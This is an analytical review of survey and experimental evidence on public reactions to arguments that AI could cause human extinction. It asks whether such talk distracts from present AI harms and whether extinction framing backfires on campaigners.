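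The AI Policy Institute attached objections to many of the options, so respondents saw something like both sides. But the results don't show what people would have chosen without the objections. Answers also depended heavily on which options the survey offered. A ban on local data centers won 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. Someone could choose the ban in the first case and the rules in the second without having changed their mind.

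The two surveys found opposite age patterns. In the institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of adults aged 18 to 25 saw AI as highly risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The samples and dates differed, but so did the questions, and a young person might think AI very risky and still find it exciting. Because the age pattern reverses between surveys that asked different questions, it is a poor guide to who would resist an extinction argument.

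Party differences are clearer on questions about jobs and government. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI. A significant share thought it would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People with these beliefs were more likely to favor policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and the researchers conclude that such beliefs already divide voters along party lines. Eom and colleagues found that 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. Apparently, Americans who agree that AI is risky can still want different things from the government.

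Borwein and colleagues describe voters as polarizing, but they measured existing beliefs, not how those beliefs changed after people heard an argument. Supporters of different parties may have begun with different views of business and government, or heard different things about AI. Magistro plans to track such beliefs in four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If the party gap grows, the surveys will show when, but they won't show whether arguments caused it, because voters might be following their party's leaders instead.

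## Does talk of extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

Many critics of the extinction argument rely on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction reduces concern about harms AI causes now. Only one set of experiments seems to have tested this directly. In those experiments, headlines about extinction did not reliably lower people's ratings of present harms and sometimes raised them, although a small fall on one measure remains possible. But the critics are often talking about governments, newspapers and funders, and surveys of the public can't show how those institutions behave.

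### What the critics claim

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes a passage that compares talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial's main complaints are that doomsday stories fuel a race between nations to develop AI and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editorial also argues that the race brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

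Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate labs of using alarming research reports to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios, and urged the public and regulators not to be misled.

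In Noema magazine, Blake Richards and three colleagues warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a dramatic topic can take up a whole society's attention.

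Some people who made this complaint took the long-term danger seriously. Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Techdirt in 2023, called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. The complaint is still common. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the extinction thesis primarily an ideological distraction. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

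Price, a philosopher, replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and that sensible regulation has to deal with both. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this favors studying the two together. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to give extinction some attention even if this leaves less for present harms, but it isn't evidence about whether it does.

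The distraction hypothesis combines at least three claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job losses. The second is that journalists and politicians spend less time on present harms because they are busy with extinction. The third is that money and laws go to preventing extinction instead of addressing present harms. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a government might neglect biased hiring software even though voters remain just as worried about it.

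### A finite pool of worry

The psychological claim resembles an older idea about environmental problems. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she uses this idea to explain why Americans' concern about climate change dipped after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and again during the 2008 financial crisis.

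The rival idea, affect generalization, is that someone frightened by one threat feels more vulnerable in general and becomes more worried about other threats.

Researchers could test both ideas during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it suddenly gave almost everyone a new worry. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

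Yet people were talking about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following six months. Tweets about COVID-19 made up only about 1.5% of the total, far too few to have caused this drop just by adding to the total. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, which also used the start of the pandemic as a natural experiment. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention, but they found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

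Other researchers have found signs of crowding out. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from 2018–2019 and 2022 in the Chinese city of Nanjing. People rated the risk from air pollution significantly lower during the pandemic. The air had also become cleaner, and people trusted the government more to control pollution, but neither change explained the lower ratings in the study's statistical model. However, the study had no comparison city without a pandemic, so other changes over those years could have lowered the ratings. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's worries, calls the evidence mixed on whether people have a finite pool of worry.

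Attention and worry may still be linked over a longer period. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening after focusing on it, even briefly. If newspapers replaced stories about biased algorithms with stories about extinction, readers might gradually become less worried about bias, even if no single story about extinction had that effect.

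It's also unclear how well the analogy fits AI. A pandemic and climate change are separate problems, whereas extinction risk from AI and AI bias involve the same technology and often the same companies. Someone who comes to distrust those companies over one issue may also distrust them over the other. Even if worry is finite, people who worry more about extinction could worry less about crime or their commute rather than about deepfakes.

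### Five headlines and ten thousand people

The most direct test of the psychological claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, balanced by ideology and sex, and nobody took part in more than one study. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

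Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the three reading groups.

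Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realized that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

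The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Both results remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Study 3 also used a ten-point version of the scale, on which the rise was 0.31 and not significant after correction. The headlines therefore had some effect on beliefs about existential harm.

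| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
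| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates of the effect on concern about present harms are positive, and only one, an increase, is clearly significant after correction. On the five-point capability scale, ratings for present harms rose about half as much as those for existential risks, or slightly more. In Study 3, ratings rose by 0.25 for existential risks and by 0.12 for present harms (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.22). If worry had simply moved from one kind of harm to the other, ratings for present harms would have fallen by 0.25.

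This looks like affect generalization, but another explanation is that headlines about AI ending the world depict AI as extremely powerful, so readers may conclude that it is more capable of everything. That would partly support Hanna and Bender, who call extinction talk a form of hype. Researchers could check whether the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to bring benefits.

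### The result that favors the hypothesis

In Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. This is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis in the three studies. The p-value was below 0.005 before correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual threshold.

The same people rated present harms 0.36 points more likely, so they seem to have thought these harms more probable but less important. A contrast effect could explain this. Job losses may look less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, and that person might rate them lower while caring about them as much as before.

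Study 3 found a rise of 0.11 rather than a fall. The two estimates differ by about 0.53 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time, so other differences between the studies may have contributed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but none in Study 3 were. Each person in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. The control group in Study 3 therefore also had several catastrophes to compare, which may have weakened any contrast effect. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so anyone can check whether the fall in Study 2 came mainly from the British participants.

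Ratings of impact may also be a poor measure of concern. On average, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about as high as that of immediate risks and benefits. Few people can really believe that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software. Participants may have read the question as asking whether each outcome was serious, or given almost everything a high rating.

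### What a null result rules out

A result that isn't significant does not show that the effect is zero. The 95% interval shows how large an effect the data still allow, and the published figures are enough to estimate it. For impact in Study 3, the effect is 0.11 and the p-value is 0.45. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.11 ÷ 0.76, or roughly 0.145. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

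0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

Study 3 therefore rules out a fall of half a point on the ten-point scale, but not one of 0.1 or 0.15. By the same calculation, the intervals on that scale are about −0.18 to 0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to 0.39 for capability. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability for existential harm by only 0.31 on a ten-point scale. A fall of 0.15 in concern about present harms would be small in absolute terms, but about half as large as this intended effect.

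If the test had needed no correction, Study 3 would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in impact as large as the 0.42 found in Study 2. Its chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 was below one in three.

Averaging Studies 2 and 3, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a fall in impact of roughly 0.15 points and a rise in likelihood of roughly 0.18 points. Both intervals just include zero. These averages are rough, especially for impact, where the two studies differ by more than chance would easily explain. But they suggest that the article's title is too confident about impact, and that citing only the fall in impact would leave out an equally uncertain rise in likelihood.

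To show that an effect is absent, researchers can set in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything that large. With a threshold of a 0.25-point fall, Study 3 would rule out a meaningful distraction effect on all three measures, but with a threshold of 0.1 points it would not do so on any of the ten-point scales.

In the University of Zurich's article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. This conclusion is more cautious than the article's title, and the data support it well.

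### Ratings and rankings

A participant can rate every harm nine out of ten without choosing between them, but a legislator with limited time or a donor with limited money has to prioritize.

For example, someone might initially rate their concern about job losses 8, misinformation 7 and extinction 5. After reading about extinction, they raise it to 7.5 and leave the other two unchanged. Misinformation drops from second place to third, even though their concern about it has not fallen. If they only have time to act on their top two problems, they will no longer act on misinformation.

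Experts also rank risks differently when they pick their top concerns than when they rate each risk's severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th when experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th by severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could pick their top three from the whole list.

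Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, also by likelihood. They also measured whether people supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, how important they considered other societal issues, and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI policies. These were among 19 outcomes across the studies, but Hoes and Gilardi report results only for capability, likelihood and impact, which they treat as their key measures. They write that immediate harms remained people's top priorities after they read the extinction headlines, but that could be true even if extinction had moved up from tenth place to fourth.

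The ranking and petition data would therefore help, though a ranking has the opposite weakness. If extinction moves up a list, something else must move down, so a ranking can suggest distraction even when nobody has become less concerned about anything. The petition has a different limitation, because people who sign it can still sign another. A better test might give each person $5 and let them keep some of it and divide the rest among a charity that fights AI discrimination, one that works to prevent AI catastrophes and one unrelated to AI. This would show whether extra money for preventing catastrophes came from the charity that fights discrimination or from somewhere else.

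None of the three main ratings measures worry directly either. People can think a harm is likely and serious without worrying much about it, as the 2023 polls on extinction showed. The distraction hypothesis is about attention and concern, so researchers should also ask people how worried they are, or what they want their representative to work on.

### Objections to the experiments

Headlines that ChatGPT rewrote to sound like the *New York Times* were strong enough to change beliefs about existential harm, but only by about a quarter of a point. If concern about present harms fell by half as much, the drop would be about an eighth of a point, which would usually be too small for these studies to detect on a ten-point scale. A documentary or a book might have a large enough effect to reveal a drop, if there is one.

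The five headlines also take only a minute or two to read, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The control group had lived through that coverage, including the publicity around the Center for AI Safety's statement a year earlier, and still considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But the coverage may have lowered concern about present harms in all the groups before the experiments began, and comparing them could not reveal that.

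People were already quite concerned about present harms, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise, which makes a fall easier to detect. But long-held concerns may be hard to dislodge. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020. Worry about losing jobs to AI may be similarly lasting. Concern about a newer or less familiar harm, such as wage theft by management software, might be easier to displace.

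Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they had good reason to correct for multiple tests. But a strict correction also makes it easier to conclude that an effect is absent, which was their main conclusion. The fall in impact in Study 2 would have counted as a finding if it had been the only test. The correction also removed three rises in ratings of existential or present harms, so it did not consistently favor one side.

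The most serious gap is that no participants read a mixture of headlines. The experiments compare reading about extinction with reading nothing, but critics say that extinction stories replace stories about present harms. Suppose headlines about present harms raise concern about those harms by 0.4 points, and headlines about extinction raise it by 0.1. Reading an additional story about extinction would then raise concern about present harms by 0.1 points, but reading it in place of a story about present harms would leave that concern 0.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

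Hoes and Gilardi could estimate the effect of reading extinction headlines instead of immediate-risk headlines by comparing those two groups, since each read five headlines. Their article gives regression results only for the extinction headlines. A future experiment could give everyone five headlines and vary how many are about extinction, from none to five. It could also test whether stories about present harms reduce concern about extinction.

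No one appears to have published a replication, and other experiments cannot substitute for one. Palm and colleagues, for instance, measured beliefs about AI's impact in general. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaign messages about concrete harms work better than messages about extinction, but even if that is true, it does not show that one kind of message weakens the other.

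### Do worries about AI go together?

If worries about AI compete, people who are very concerned about extinction should be less concerned about present harms than others are. Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which sorts answers into groups that tend to vary together, and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. A high rating for misinformation therefore predicts a high rating for bias better than it predicts a high rating for extinction. But separate groups can still be positively correlated, as mathematics and reading scores are, so people who worry more about one kind of risk may also worry more about the other.

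Even a strong positive correlation between concern about extinction and concern about present harms would be weak evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract from those harms. Anxious people may rate every danger highly, and people who dislike technology companies may believe anything bad about their products. Learning about extinction could still slightly reduce these people's concern about bias while leaving it well above average. The rise in capability ratings after the extinction headlines is better evidence that worry about one risk can increase worry about another, because participants were randomly assigned to read the headlines.

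Trends over time have a similar problem. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as extinction became a more popular topic, and that AI ethics organizations kept receiving funding. This counts against a dramatic collapse of interest in present harms. But ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI in 2023, so searches about present harms might have grown more without the talk of extinction.

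A fall in concern about extinction can also be used to test for crowding out. The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey found a steep fall in concern about losing control of AI. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, concern about its other harms should have risen in the same countries. The best test would survey the same people repeatedly, to see whether those who became less concerned about extinction were the ones who became more concerned about something else.

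### Newspapers, laws and money

Most of the original complaints were about powerful people. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists accuse tech leaders of monopolizing the discussion and criticize reporters for inviting them to predict disaster. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against a simple version of the crowding-out hypothesis for individuals, but don't settle what happens to regulation, funding and institutional agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

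Swoboda and colleagues examine this broader argument. They identify four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it attracts hype and investment, it helps tech executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

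Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than fear of AI does, and that it also explains the fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

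These examples show that politicians did not abandon present harms, but without a control group of governments, they can't show whether present harms would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such campaigns do damage.

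Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do little to prevent extinction, so an organization with a limited budget might have to choose. Other measures, such as an audit requirement, could help with both by uncovering discriminatory decisions as well as dangerous abilities.

The British AI summit of 2023 emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for a meeting about global problems, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers had moved away from the subject by the Paris summit of 2025, and approves of the change because resources are limited. If talk of extinction had been crowding out other topics, present harms should have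 gained time and money after Paris. Researchers could check this in summit declarations, research budgets and parliamentary committee records.

When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in April 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong in 2023 about the distraction argument, and that he had been saying so publicly for more than a year. He distinguished effects on individual opinions, which the experiments had tested, from effects on the groups that lobby governments, which they had not tested. He also didn't think events had confirmed the second worry. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

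## Does extinction framing ever backfire?

No published experiment seems to show that an extinction argument makes people less concerned about extinction on average. People who say these arguments backfire often mean a different effect, such as readers distrusting the author, agreeing but not acting, or changing their minds about a related question.

### Four meanings of backfire

Suppose a campaign group publishes an essay warning that AI could kill everyone, and asks readers to sign a petition for mandatory safety tests. The essay might lower readers' P(doom). It might damage the group's credibility, so people discount what it publishes next. Readers might accept the warning but not sign. Or they might come away with other attitudes the group doesn't want, such as the belief that safety tests are pointless.

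A fall in P(doom) is backfire in the strict sense. Failure to sign counts as backfire only if readers sign less often than people who never saw the essay. A loss of credibility or an unwanted change in other attitudes is a drawback that the group may accept if the essay does enough good. Researchers would have to measure P(doom), trust, signatures and other attitudes separately, each against a control group. No study of extinction arguments seems to have done all of this.

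### Does concern fall?

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) is the best-known evidence that persuasion can backfire. Participants read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and a randomly chosen group also read a correction. In two of the studies, the correction strengthened the false belief among people already inclined toward it. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction were more likely to believe it had them than conservatives who saw no correction.

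Other researchers have struggled to replicate the effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. Wood and Porter chose divisive issues, where backfire seemed most likely, and found none. An earlier version of the study, described in Poynter (2016), tested 36 issues and found backfire only on Iraq's weapons. That backfire disappeared when they simplified the correction's wording. One case in 36 isn't surprising, because if a correction has no effect, a test at the usual 0.05 threshold will wrongly show backfire 2.5% of the time, or about 0.9 times in 36 tests.

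These experiments corrected false factual claims, whereas an extinction argument is a forecast that nobody can check yet. A reader who finds the forecast absurd can ignore it and remain as concerned as before. Concern falls only if the argument gives the reader some reason to think extinction is less likely. An unconvincing argument might do that if the reader assumes it is the best one available. An expert estimate lower than the reader's own might also do that, as may have happened in the AI Impacts survey.

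Average concern rose after most of the warnings tested, but it could still have fallen in some subgroups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average among self-described experts fell, but only two of them had changed their answers. Estimates also fell in the AI Impacts survey, but this followed counterarguments, so it would be evidence that rebuttals work rather than that warnings backfire.

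The best evidence about people likely to resist a warning comes from an experiment on automation and jobs by Battiston and colleagues, who asked participants for their views before showing them a politician's statement. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out as optimists. If the warning had backfired, their concern should have fallen. Pessimists probably changed less because they had less room to become more worried, but that can't explain why the optimists became more concerned. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or between the three countries.

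Some campaigners point instead to a steep fall in concern about losing control of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes this finding to a Seismic Foundation survey, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, write that concern has held steady at around 60%. Even if concern had fallen, that wouldn't show that extinction arguments caused the fall, since many people were getting used to AI during those years.

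### Does the messenger lose credibility?

Readers of Roniger's fear article found it less credible, but she didn't ask them about whoever might have published it. A reader can find one article overblown and still trust the newspaper that ran it.

In Engagious's first round of focus groups, conservatives doubted the AI leaders' warnings, but participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that people can disbelieve a warning without turning against the policies that come with it, although Engagious did not randomize who heard which script.

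Researchers could test whether extinction warnings damage an organization's credibility by showing half the participants an extinction warning from a named organization and the other half its warning about deepfakes. Everyone would then read an unrelated report from the same organization and rate how much they believed it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and a single session couldn't show whether an organization loses credibility over several years by predicting disasters that don't happen.

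### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, tested which warnings people thought most likely to make them act. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

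Of the six themes, jobs scored highest overall, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics".

This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating every message highly. In the simplest version, a message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people chose it as most compelling, minus the percentage in which they chose it as least compelling. For example, an extinction message that people chose as most compelling in 10% of its appearances and least compelling in 40% would score −30. Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times across the sample.

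Every question has one winner and one loser, so the scores average out at zero however good or bad the messages are. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all 18 make people more willing to act. Here are two invented cases, with each message's effect on willingness to sign a petition, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

| Message | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
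| Jobs | +12 | +3 |
| Children | +10 | +1 |
| Existential risk | +4 | −5 |

The extinction message works in case A and backfires in case B, but the messages rank in the same order, with the same gaps between them, in both cases. People who judged the messages accurately would therefore give identical answers in both. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a control group that read no message, so their test can't show which case is closer to the truth. Social Change Lab's British trial, in which extinction also ranked last, seems to have used a relative index with the same limitation.

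MaxDiff also measures what people find compelling, which may not be what changes their beliefs or behavior, as the music placebo in the AI Impacts survey suggests. Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average, while the other two averaged zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues campaign to reduce AI risk, and they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They have no obvious motive to dismiss the danger, but they do have a stake in their advice to start with jobs and children. Their claim that a movement built around catastrophic risk could be "even counterproductive" goes beyond their data.

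### Does fear of death explain the ranking?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages might fail: people underestimate exponential growth, struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience, and avoid reminders of death. Only the third is a clear reason to expect backfire. It comes from terror management theory, which dates from the 1980s and holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that someone who reads that everyone will die is likely to dismiss the message and hold more tightly to existing beliefs.

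In a typical experiment on terror management theory, some participants write about their own death and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, they rate essays that praise or criticize their country. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favor the patriotic essays more strongly.

This prediction has a poor replication record. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues) repeated a classic version of the experiment with more than 2,000 people in 21 labs, some of which had help from the original researchers. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval −0.03 to 0.17). *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports more failed replications.

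*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, is less negative. It finds signs of real effects in some studies, but most studies had too few participants and many individual results may be spurious. The review advises researchers planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, or a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. A study would need nearly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, but one of the founding studies had only 32 participants in total.

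Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found more support for the theory's starting point, that writing about death brings death to mind. In 22 labs across 11 countries, about 3,400 people wrote about either death or dental pain. Some then completed partial words, such as COFF followed by two blanks, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially when they did the task immediately. Rife and colleagues did not test whether people then reject what they read.

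Even if terror management theory were sound, it would explain the ranking poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about existential risk. The theme of children was among the strongest, even though focus group participants who discussed it repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, both themes should have scored lower. A lack of personal connection to existential risk explains the ranking better, since nearly everyone has a job or knows a child. It also fits Ward's finding that stories about AI risks work better with an individual victim. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that fear of death affects how people respond to messages about AI.

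### Do warnings make people less willing to act?

Battiston and colleagues' results for the one-sided warning don't support the idea that such warnings backfire, although their paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", suggests that they do. The researchers randomly assigned people to the optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement, or to none, and then asked which of three matching petitions they would sign, if any.

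In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered this by 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition (down 2.3 points). The balanced statement lowered it by 3.5 points, almost entirely because fewer people chose the optimistic petition (down 3.4). The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of the petitions.

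The pessimistic statement could still have reduced willingness to sign by a point or two, because the margin of error was about 2.5 points either way, judging by the p-values for the other two statements. For the same reason, the three statements may have differed less in their effects than the significance tests suggest.

The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention, so people evidently accepted its message, but they did not become more willing to sign a petition. The statement failed to mobilize them, but it did not backfire. Willingness to sign fell after the other statements, mainly among people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Hearing that the future was uncertain or bright may have given them less reason to pick a petition.

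About 43% of all participants said they would sign the petition, but only around 3% did so on Change.org after following a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement affected real signatures.

The experiment is useful because it measured a warning's effect on action against a control group, but the warning was about automation and jobs, not extinction.

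### Side effects on other attitudes

Hou and colleagues came closer to testing an extinction message for side effects. The 97 people who read their Doomsday packet, which described catastrophic risks and other major harms, became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called the Bayes factor. For confidence in testing, the Bayes factor was about 37. The result for fears of losing control to AI, the question closest to extinction, was inconclusive.

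A warning about AI should make people less positive about it, so that change is hardly a sign of backfire. The loss of confidence in testing is a bigger problem for campaigners who want mandatory tests, because people who think tests don't work may see little point in requiring them. Those people might instead want something stricter, such as a ban. Hou and colleagues did not ask about mandatory tests or a ban.

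The drop in confidence in testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about testing before the packet and a different set afterwards. Everyone got the same two sets in the same order. If the later questions drew more skeptical answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the Doomsday readers with readers of the other four packets, who answered the same questions, would solve this problem. But the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with those readers' earlier ones.

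Talk of AI as a threat in its own right may also take attention away from the people behind it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, argues that people who see AI as humanity's opponent tend to overlook its designers and users. Hou and colleagues found some evidence against one version of this concern. They described harms involving AI and asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. After the Doomsday packet, the rankings of users and developers barely changed, with Bayes factors of 4.8 and 3.3 in favor of no change. The result for the AI system was inconclusive, but the three ranks add up to six, so its rank can't have moved far if the other two barely changed.

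Participants who read the doomsday material used more human terms when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the printed Bayes factor of 2.671 would normally count as weak evidence. It may be a misprint for 2,671.

The FrameWorks Institute also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, with control groups that read nothing. The messages explained how AI works, how it can be biased and who should be responsible for it. None warned of extinction, so the experiments can't show whether extinction framing backfires.

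FrameWorks' interviews and focus groups are more relevant, though they had no control group. Some participants who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured after reading a definition that said AI finds patterns in data and has no consciousness. FrameWorks regards such fears as a misconception and wants to make them less prominent so that people can discuss bias. But the definition doesn't answer the extinction argument, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. FrameWorks also warns that the definition may reinforce the belief that AI is objective and free of error.

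A fall in concern about present harms would be another side effect of extinction messages, but Hoes and Gilardi did not find one consistently.

### A verdict on each meaning

Extinction arguments probably don't lower average concern about extinction. They may lower it among a few people, such as readers who learn that experts are less worried than they are, but no study with a control group and enough participants has shown this.

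Campaigners could plausibly lose credibility by warning of extinction, but researchers have barely tested this. Readers can find a frightening article less believable, but nobody has checked whether they then trust its source less.

People often agree with a warning without acting on it. Extinction came last in two comparisons of what moves people to act, so it may be a poor choice for a campaign that wants signatures. Backfire would mean that people who read about extinction were less willing to act than people who read nothing, and neither set of published results shows this.

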